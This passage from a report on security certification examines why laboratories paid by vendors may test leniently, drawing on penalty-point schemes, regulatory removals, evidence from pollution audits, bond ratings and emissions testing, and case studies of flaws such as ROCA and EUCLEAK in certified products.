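$$w = \frac{G}{d \times L} = \frac{200{,}000}{0.2 \times 2{,}000{,}000} = 0.5$$

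The expected penalty therefore exceeds the gain only if withdrawal follows more than half of all detections. If it follows one in twenty, the expected penalty is $20,000, a tenth of the gain.

The required share depends heavily on how good the certification body is at spotting careless work.

| Chance of detecting laxity | Share of detections that must end in withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 5% | Withdrawal cannot deter |
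| 10% | Even certain withdrawal only breaks even |
| 20% | More than 50% |
| 40% | More than 25% |

These figures are invented, and no published data would supply the real ones. Murdoch and colleagues report that strict laboratories complained of losing business, which is some evidence that *G* is above zero, but a laboratory might say that about any lost contract.

Managers also have to guess *w*, and the obvious way is to look at the past. If certifiers had caught serious laxity 30 times and never withdrawn a licence, the true rate of withdrawal would very likely be below about 10%. If they had caught it only twice, the absence of withdrawals would be almost no evidence of the true rate. The schemes have not published how many times certifiers caught serious laxity.

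The formula can also accommodate CESG's defence. A certification body that finds careless work can refuse the certificate until the laboratory repeats the tests, and it can watch the next few evaluations more closely. If those measures cost the laboratory *R* each time, laxity pays only if

$$G > d \times (R + w \times L)$$

If *R* is $300,000, the certification body needs to withdraw the licence after only 35% of detections in the example, down from 50%. If *R* reaches $1 million, it never needs to withdraw a licence, because 0.2 × $1 million equals the gain. So the "more elegant approaches" could work without any withdrawals, but they would have to cost the laboratory about five times what it gained, and asking it to correct a report would not be enough.

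When a licence is very valuable, losing it is a heavier penalty, but officials may therefore be less willing to revoke it, particularly if the company does little besides evaluation. A large company with many other businesses has less to fear from losing its licence.

In 2008 the Cambridge researchers proposed rewards that would also have changed the certifiers' incentives. Certification bodies would pay anyone who found a vulnerability in an evaluated product on which the public had to rely, $10,000 if the evaluation was at EAL3 and $100,000 if it was at EAL4. Outsiders would then have a reason to look for flaws, which raises *d*. A careless laboratory would cost its certification body money, which should raise *w*. Five flaws a year in one laboratory's EAL4 products would cost $500,000, and the officials paying would soon question whether that laboratory should keep its licence.

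### Penalty points for laboratories

The United States has tried a more mechanical approach, starting with the laboratories that test encryption products for the government's Cryptographic Module Validation Program. Vendors choose and pay these laboratories, and government reviewers check their reports. The programme kept receiving deficient reports, although it already charged extra fees when a report needed a lot of back-and-forth. NIST, which accredits the laboratories, had no system for classifying the errors, so it introduced penalty points modelled on those that drivers collect for traffic offences (NIST 2015).

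NIAP, which runs the American Common Criteria scheme, had a similar problem. Faulty evidence from laboratories delayed evaluations or ended them early, and cost the government and vendors money. NIST (2018) extended the points system to Common Criteria laboratories, and required each to complete a commercial evaluation every year instead of every two years.

| Points | Cryptographic testing, from 2015 | Common Criteria, from 2018 |
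|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too many products in one report | No such category |
| 1 | Lesser categories of extra review | Poor project management, such as an outdated schedule |
| 3 | Missing documents or an incomplete report | Missing documents, an incomplete report or a missed schedule |
| 5 | A security-related error or an inaccurate account of the product | A security-related error or an inaccurate account of the product |

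A laboratory that reaches 12 points within two years faces suspension of its accreditation for that kind of testing. NIST decides case by case what the laboratory must do to regain its accreditation. Both point systems began with a trial period, three months for cryptographic testing and six for the Common Criteria. NIST cleared every laboratory's points after the trial.

The points system addresses some of the reasons officials hold back from suspending laboratories. Reviewers record each error when they find it, and the rules require suspension at 12 points, so officials do not have to decide whether a laboratory has become an embarrassment. A written tally should also be easier to defend against a legal challenge. And because suspension is not permanent, it may cast less doubt on the laboratory's earlier certificates.

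Under the Common Criteria version of the points system, a laboratory that misses four schedules collects 12 points and faces suspension, while one that makes two security-related errors collects 10 and does not. NIAP has good reasons to discourage delay, but this system gives a laboratory that is running late an extra reason to stop looking for flaws.

Reviewers also give penalty points only for problems they can see in the laboratory's work. If an evaluator barely searches for vulnerabilities but writes a tidy report, the reviewers may find nothing to penalise. The published rules do not add points when somebody later finds a serious flaw in the product.

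The chance of suspension also depends on how many evaluations a laboratory does, because NIST's bulletins do not adjust the points limit for that number. Suppose a laboratory is careless in every evaluation, and each one has a one-in-five chance of earning it five points. Three such penalties would put it over the limit. The probability of that within two years is about 32% if it does ten evaluations and about 79% if it does twenty.

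A fixed two-year counting period can create a further loophole if points expire when it ends. A laboratory could collect 10 points in the last month of one period and 10 in the first month of the next without reaching 12 in either. NIST (2023) changed the cryptographic system to a running two-year count, which would add those points together. The Common Criteria system appears to have kept the fixed period. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), a web page updated in April 2025, still refers to fewer than 12 points "during a defined two-year period of accreditation".

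No suspension under either system is publicly known, but outsiders would find one hard to notice. Reviewers tell the laboratory about its points and send monthly reports to NIST's accreditation programme, but the bulletins do not provide for publishing the totals. Vendors and buyers therefore cannot tell a laboratory with no points from one with 11, and a laboratory loses no customers over its points until it is suspended.

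### Laboratories removed because of their owners

From 2025 another American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), removed many laboratories, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well they tested. The FCC recognises outside laboratories that check whether electronic devices use the right radio frequencies and safe power levels. In May 2025 it adopted a rule against foreign control, which barred any laboratory "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the direction of" a prohibited entity, a category based on other federal agencies' findings about national security (FCC, 2025).

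The rule took effect in September, and on the 8th the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The recognition of four others had already expired. On 12 February, the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) withdrew recognition from Telecommunication Technology Labs, part of the Chinese institute CAICT. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026) reported that four laboratories had lost recognition over their ties to the Chinese government. By 30 April the FCC (2026) had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories.

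In October 2026 the FCC also voted to exclude laboratories and certification bodies in countries that do not give American ones equal treatment. Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) gives December 2028 as the starting date. In November the FCC removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen because of a state-owned stake in the company, about four months after opening the case in July (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

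Under the ownership rule, the FCC must remove a laboratory with an unacceptable owner even if its testing is excellent. The rule does not cover careless testing by laboratories whose owners are acceptable. The removals are therefore weak evidence of whether regulators will punish poor testing, but they do show that a regulator can remove many laboratories within a year when it has a clear rule and wants to use it.

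Poor testing did play a part in one case. In June 2026 the FCC announced that 33 device registrations had relied on identical test reports from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" by its staff. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* reported that the FCC would begin proceedings to end the laboratory's recognition.

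SLG-CPC was unusually easy to catch. Officials could see that the reports were the same without retesting any devices, and they could establish a laboratory's ownership from documents. To prove that a Common Criteria laboratory had searched a firewall carelessly, an official would usually have to repeat much of the search, find something the laboratory had missed, and show that a competent evaluator would have found it. The official would also be criticising a report that the certification body had already approved.

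In April 2026 the FCC adopted measures that could help with less obvious failures. It planned better checks on products already on sale and confidential channels through which people in the industry could report violations. Laboratories would also have to disclose where they did their testing and how many employees did it, which might expose a laboratory that produced more reports than its staff could plausibly have written.

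## What happens in other industries when the inspected party picks the inspector

Nobody has run a controlled test of who should choose or pay a security laboratory. But other industries also let the inspected party choose and pay its inspector, and in a few of them researchers could compare the inspectors' reports with an independent measurement. The best study comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists worked with the pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of a group of factories and keep them the same for the rest.

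### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required a yearly environmental audit of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. They had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. The licensing of security laboratories has similar safeguards, but not compulsory rotation.

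The audits worked badly. Factories in the study that kept the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

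1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning. The researchers called these repeats backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

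Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at factories under the old rules, which exposed the cheating. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, with 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

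The table covers all the pollutants together. The figures for the new rules come from adding up the study's estimated effects.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Backcheck readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes, but some cheating continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14% of readings in that range.

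In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more honestly at factories under the new rules than at those under the old. This is probably the trial's most useful result for anyone who runs a licensing scheme, because it suggests that if a regulator expelled the worst auditors but kept the old rules, their replacements would soon cheat too.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The improvement was in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

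The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When it found a factory at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For factories less than one and a half times over the limit, the figure was under 10%, so owners of mildly polluting factories had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, a more honest evaluation of a firewall would protect a hospital only if the certification body then refused the certificate or the hospital declined to buy.

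Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

The Gujarat results do not prove that inspected companies should stop paying their inspectors, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. No group chose its own auditor while the central fund paid, or paid an auditor whom someone else had assigned. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

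The researchers also doubted that any of the changes would work alone. If the fund had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept shopping for a lenient one. Without backchecks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fees or shared the extra money with the factory. And if factories had kept the choice, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks.

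There are hints that two of the components helped, the accuracy bonuses and the backchecks, but neither hint concerns who chose or paid the auditor. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, just as the bonuses began. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same moment. The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. Once the colleges started visiting factories that were under the old rules, auditors who had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at those factories.

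Backchecks would also be the hardest part to copy in computer security. A second team can take water from the same drain ten days later and expect a similar reading, but two competent laboratories may find different flaws in the same firewall. A mismatch would therefore not show that either had been careless. Planting known flaws would solve this problem, but only for the kinds of flaw somebody had thought to plant.

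Gujarat also started from a worse position than the Common Criteria. Its regulator barely reviewed the audits, while a Common Criteria certification body reviews every evaluation that leads to a certificate. If certifiers already catch the most obvious failures, the same reform would have less to fix.

Frequent random assignment could be expensive too. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's business. This applies to security evaluation, since vendors' engineers used to spend two or three weeks training the NSA's evaluators. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

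### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors used to pay for the grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

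Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers instead. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a general improvement in bond quality should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the gap unchanged.

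Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This increase cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised ratings only where its conflict of interest was larger, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had weaker credit.

A small average bias can therefore be worth a lot to the company that benefits from it. The study does not fully separate the effect of paying the rater from the effect of choosing one, because an issuer that pays for a rating can also threaten not to buy it.

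A higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one. Samuel Bonsall studied the same switch in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) and found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting default. He argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to nonpublic information, which would explain why S&P's ratings rose.

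Both explanations may be partly right. Better information could explain higher grades for some weak borrowers, about whom outsiders know least, but it less easily explains higher grades for the bonds with the highest fees. Bonsall's argument applies to security laboratories, which need the vendor's design documents and access to its engineers. But the NSA got both from vendors that neither chose nor paid its evaluators. A scheme can make cooperation a condition of certification without letting the vendor choose the laboratory.

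Bonsall and other researchers later used data on 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 to examine whether reputation restrains credit rating agencies (Weidner, 2022, *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters*). Ratings were more accurate and timely for riskier companies, and the agencies were much less likely to misjudge riskier companies that later went bankrupt. Bonsall's explanation is that the agencies put their best analysts on risky clients because a bankruptcy soon after a good rating is embarrassing.

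This is good evidence that an inspector can be careful with a client that pays it. But it compares riskier and safer clients under the same payment system, so it cannot show whether ratings would have been better if investors had paid. Security laboratories also have less reputation to lose than rating agencies do. Three agencies do at least 95% of the corporate bond business under their own names, and bankruptcies are widely reported. A flaw in a firewall can stay hidden for years, and the national certificate is the same whichever laboratory did the work, so reputation restrains laboratories less than it does inspectors in Lerner and Tirole's model.

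Making the relying party pay does not always help either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Under financial regulations, a better rating can let an investor hold less capital against a bond, so some investors want risky, high-yield bonds to be rated as safe. A US government agency that wanted a particular firewall, but could buy only certified products, would have had a similar reason to welcome a lenient evaluation.

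### Car owners and the garages that test emissions

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The car's owner chooses the garage and pays a price fixed by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Some stations had many more rivals nearby than others.

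Most stations also do repairs, which earn them far more than the test does. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could cost over $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back to the same station the next year. A mechanic who wants to keep a customer can erase the fault codes in the car's computer just before the test.

Each additional inspection station within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls, and by about 0.09 with all of them included. Since 7% of cars failed, one more competitor let through roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times as large an effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six.

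This is a small effect, and crowded neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in ways that could influence pass rates. The researchers adjusted for mileage, model, age and area, but three other comparisons are more convincing:

- The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but hardly at all for newer ones. The rules made it easier to get away with erasing the codes on the older cars.
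- Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones. New stations badly needed customers, and 40% of them closed within a year.

Together these make fraud a much better explanation than some harmless difference between busy and quiet areas.

In 2010 New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of inspection stations, which, together with customers' complaints, led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. This enforcement contrasts sharply with the Common Criteria, although New York could lose 66 garages without anybody having trouble finding a test, while Britain had only five security laboratories in the 1990s. Even with this enforcement, stations that faced more competition passed more cars.

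The study supports Anderson's claim that inspectors become more lenient when clients can easily go elsewhere. It also suggests that licensing more security laboratories, or recognising foreign ones, encourages leniency even though it adds capacity and lowers prices. It does not show what would happen if someone else paid, since car owners always did. Because the state fixed the price, stations could compete on little besides leniency and convenience. Laboratories can also compete on price, but price competition did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

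### Privacy seals and the websites that wanted them

The companies that apply for certification can be a problem, as well as the inspectors. Economists call it *adverse selection* when the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should worry about, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. Similarly, a certificate that is easy to get may appeal most to companies that have trouble earning trust in other ways.

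Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this among websites that displayed privacy seals. He took about half a million popular sites and used automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor, which gave each site an email address to see how much junk mail followed and checked its downloads for spyware. A seal should make a visitor more confident only if

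$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. For TRUSTe, the best-known seal, the reverse was true. It appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). As a result, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Untrustworthy sites were still more likely to have the seal when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

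A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites out of 287 (about 1%), although the numbers were too small to show that the seal was a reliable sign of a trustworthy site. Both organisations charged the websites they certified, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so who paid cannot explain the difference. Edelman attributes it to how each organisation checked applicants. BBBOnLine examined them in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves.

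But BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees can be strict, but it may then attract few clients.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. These figures, like the American count of fixes from Common Criteria evaluations, do not show that the certifier found the important problems.

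TRUSTe could more fairly object that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules largely did not cover, so a site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman replies that ordinary visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, much as a hospital might assume a certificate covers more than the security target. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

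Adverse selection is probably weaker among security products than among websites, which could choose whether to seek a seal. Many security vendors needed a Common Criteria certificate to sell to governments, so both strong and weak products went through evaluation. Adverse selection is a greater risk where certification is voluntary and buyers do not look closely at what it covers.

### Financial auditors after 2002

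Publicly traded American companies must pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of directors who are independent of management now hires the auditor and oversees its work. Duflo and colleagues note that the Act also put auditors under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

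The board inspects audit firms and reports on the largest ones by name, whereas American security laboratories receive their penalty points in private. The board's August 2026 reports on the six largest firms showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). In October its staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

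These results are encouraging but do not show that the 2002 reforms caused the improvement, because there is no comparison group of similar, uninspected firms and the board itself decides what counts as a deficiency. Later figures may be harder to compare. In June 2026 the board's chair outlined an overhaul of the inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in September the board eased its quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The board had also proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to bring in an outside expert to assess their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

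Inspections of this kind could carry over to security laboratories fairly directly, but the hiring rule would not. Independent directors represent the shareholders, who lose money when a company's accounts are false, so the people choosing the auditor answer to some of the people who rely on the audit. If Calder's independent directors chose the laboratory for its firewall, they would still be acting for Calder's shareholders, while the hospital and its patients would bear most of the loss from a missed flaw.

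## Flaws found in certified products, 2000 to 2024

Security laboratories face nothing like Gujarat's backchecks. The closest equivalent is an outside researcher taking apart a certified product and finding a serious flaw. Such a flaw is clearly the laboratory's fault only if its evaluators tested carelessly. The faulty part may instead have been outside the evaluation, the attack may not have existed at the time, or the evaluators may have relied on an earlier evaluation that was wrong.

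### Certified hardware, uncertified software

Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer on an add-on card, to hold their cryptographic keys. It was the first product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the American standard for encryption equipment. To drill into it, an attacker had to get past a tamper-detecting mesh, a layer of epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

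The evaluators examined the hardware and its core software, but not IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, the program through which banks used the hardware. IBM designed this program so that no single employee could extract a key, but Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could do so.

The attack exploited the difference between short and long keys. DES, an old encryption method, uses a 56-bit key, short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility. Triple-DES uses two such keys, *L* and *R*, as the halves of a 112-bit key. It encrypts a message *m* by encrypting with *L*, decrypting with *R* and encrypting with *L* again:

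$$C = E_L(D_R(E_L(m)))$$

If *L* and *R* are the same, the middle step undoes the first and leaves ordinary DES. This kept the 4758 compatible with older equipment. To keep long keys safe, the program released them only when encrypted under another long key.

An attacker could ask the 4758 for two short keys and find both by brute force, which took two days in 2001. The program did not bind the halves of a key together, so the attacker could join half of one short key to half of the other. The 4758 accepted the result as a long key and would release the bank's other keys encrypted under it. The attacker knew both halves, so could decrypt all of those keys. The search took at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ trials, instead of the 2¹¹² needed to try every long key.

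According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate covered only the hardware, and IBM did little to tell them. A stricter laboratory would have reached the same verdict, because nobody would have asked it to examine the banking program.

### Guessable keys in Taiwan and Estonia

Many smartcards use RSA, an encryption method in which the card generates two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *N*. RSA is secure only if nobody can recover the primes from *N*.

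Taiwan gave its citizens smartcards that generated their own RSA keys. In 2013 researchers showed that the random number generators in some of these cards had failed, and different cards sometimes generated the same prime. If two cards have the public moduli *pq*₁ and *pq*₂, a computer can find their greatest common divisor, *p*, almost instantly. With this and a more elaborate method for partly predictable primes, the researchers broke 184 keys out of more than two million.

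The cards used a Renesas chip that BSI, the German certification body, had certified at EAL4+ after testing by the laboratory T-Systems GEI (*Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*). The certificate covered the chip, not the finished card. Sampling would probably not have exposed the problem, since fewer than one key in 10,000 was broken. A laboratory that generated one key on each of 100 cards would have had less than a 1% chance of finding a broken one. Evaluators would have done better to study how the random-number generator could fail and whether the card would detect the failure.

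The flaw called ROCA, which became public in 2017, came from a deliberate design choice. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, so Infineon, a German chipmaker, used a shortcut it called Fast Prime. Every prime had the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in *M*, so the chip wasted less time on bad candidates. But the shortcut also left far fewer primes to choose from, and it marked every public key. If the second prime uses *b* in place of *a*, then

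$$N = pq \equiv 65537^{a+b} \pmod M$$

An attacker could therefore recognise a vulnerable card from its public key and, with enough computing time, work out the private key without touching the card. *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech university group that found the flaw, reports it in products certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the ideas behind Fast Prime date from 2000, and the company began using it about ten years later.

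Estonia's identity cards contained the faulty library under a French certificate. Janovsky and colleagues describe how the government missed an early warning. In June 2017 an incident report went to all EU members. It named two German-certified products and a company that had built on Infineon's chips, but did not mention Infineon. Estonia's cards used the same library on a different chip. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

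### Keys that leaked through timing

The next three flaws concern ECDSA, a method of signing messages. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*. From *k*, its private key *d* and a digest *h* of the message, it computes two public numbers, *r* and *s*:

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

Here *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

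$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod n$$

By 2001, mathematicians had shown that a few bits of the secret number *k* from each of many signatures are enough to recover the private key. The chip should therefore take the same time to sign whatever the value of *k*.

A TPM is a chip that stores a computer's keys and checks its software at start-up. TPM-Fail (2019) showed that the time a TPM from STMicroelectronics took to sign depended on *k*, the secret random number used in each signature. The TPM had received a French certificate at EAL4+ only the year before.

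Minerva, from the same year, was a similar leak in a smartcard called Athena IDProtect, which France had certified in 2012. The cause seems to have been a mistake in combining two certified products. The card used a cryptographic library from Atmel, certified in 2009, that offered two sets of elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's security target, the fast functions had no protection against this kind of attack. The card's developers probably called the fast ones.

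EUCLEAK, the flaw that survived longest, was again in Infineon's library. Roche (2024) showed that an attacker could copy a YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites, after a few minutes with the opened device. The basic measuring equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

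To sign, the chip must compute *k*⁻¹. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and timing depend on the inputs. To hide *k*, the library first multiplied it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so an attacker could try every value. Infineon fixed this by making the random number as long as *k*. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work by the security firm NCC Group on reproducing the attack.

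### What happened to the certificates

The table shows how many certificates researchers have linked to each flaw. The figure for EUCLEAK comes from Roche, and the rest come from Janovsky and colleagues.

| Flaw | Certifying country | Certified since at least | Made public | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Germany, France | 2012 | 2017 | 16, plus 119 that refer to them |
| TPM-Fail | France | 2018 | 2019 | 6 |
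| Minerva | France | 2009 | 2019 | 2 confirmed; 32 refer to affected library versions |
| EUCLEAK | Germany, Netherlands | 2010 | 2024 | About 80 |

Some of these products may be safe, because a certificate can mention a faulty chip even if the product doesn't use the faulty function. For example, some German identity cards contain chips of the kind that Roche attacked but are not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

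EUCLEAK is the clearest example of how a certification body responds to a flaw. Roche told Infineon and BSI about the flaw in April 2024 and published it on 3 September. On 30 September, BSI (2024) renewed an EAL6+ certificate for a family of chips on Roche's list. The renewed certificate covers a new version of the elliptic-curve library and three older versions that Roche lists. BSI reports that no attack succeeded, "provided that all measures required by the developer are applied". Infineon had reissued the manuals for the three older versions on 26 August, so their security may now depend on card makers following the new instructions.

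BSI also certified three TPMs with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, and said it was still analysing other products. BSI (2024) describes the change in the public entry for one of them only as "optimizations and bugfixes", so a buyer reading the entry would not learn that the previous version had a serious flaw.

In August 2025 BSI (2025) certified older TPM software that Roche lists as vulnerable, but only for the process of updating it to a newer version. This is partly sensible, because owners get a tested way to install the repair and BSI no longer vouches for the old software's signatures. But a buyer who checks only the list of certified products will find the old software there, at EAL4+, until July 2028. BSI (2025) also issued a certificate for other old TPM software, and neither certificate follows a protection profile.

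The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated the chips whose certificates were renewed in September 2024, the repaired TPM listed as a bug fix, and the old TPM software certified in August 2025, so it still had its licence almost a year after EUCLEAK became public. It may not have done all the earlier evaluations. No penalty against any laboratory over these flaws is publicly known.

Certificates rarely seem to end early because of a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 that were valid for less than a year, which suggests that they ended early. Only two of the products they covered had a publicly recorded vulnerability.

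### Assurance levels and later vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues also looked for patterns across the whole Common Criteria and linked known vulnerabilities to 362 of 5,356 certificates, about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because many flaws never reach the American vulnerability database. The database had almost nothing on smartcards. Only 23 smartcard certificates matched a vulnerability, 16 of them ROCA and seven a flaw that Roche's company had found in Google's Titan security key, so the researchers left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis.

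If deeper evaluation works, products certified at higher levels should have fewer and milder vulnerabilities. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 (a higher level always goes with fewer or milder vulnerabilities) through 0 (no relationship) to +1.

| Measure of evaluation | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Depth of the search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
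| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Coverage of the tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |

A product's assurance level hardly predicts how many vulnerabilities will be found in it, but it somewhat predicts how severe they will be. The link with severity does not show that evaluation prevented severe flaws, because the kind of product could also explain it. Vendors choose the level, and different kinds of product tend to reach different levels. Severity scores also depend on the kind of product, because a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet scores higher than one that requires physical access to the device.

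The published results do not compare laboratories or national schemes, although the project's software searches the certification documents for both. Janovsky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vendor payment gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. They may be right, but their figures do not test this claim.

### Why the evaluators missed the flaws

*A scope that left the flaw out* fully explains why the IBM 4758's evaluation missed its flaw, and similar exclusions appear in other cases. In a Norwegian evaluation of a network camera, the evaluators accepted that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's network, so they probably never tested its network interface. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certificates of products in which somebody had found a vulnerability after certification. In several, the vendor argued that the flaw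 was outside the target of evaluation and gave its reasons in a confidential report.

The usual defence of ROCA is that the attack was unknown at the time. Infineon says that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness in Fast Prime and that none came to light during certification. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post on the blog of the security company RSA, calls the flaw subtle, recent and unlike the usual failures of home-made encryption. The defence is reasonable for the early evaluations but weaker for those after 2013, because the work on Taiwan's cards had by then shown that keys made from partly predictable primes could be broken in practice. Anyone who re-examined Fast Prime after that had a reason to ask how much randomness it left in its primes.

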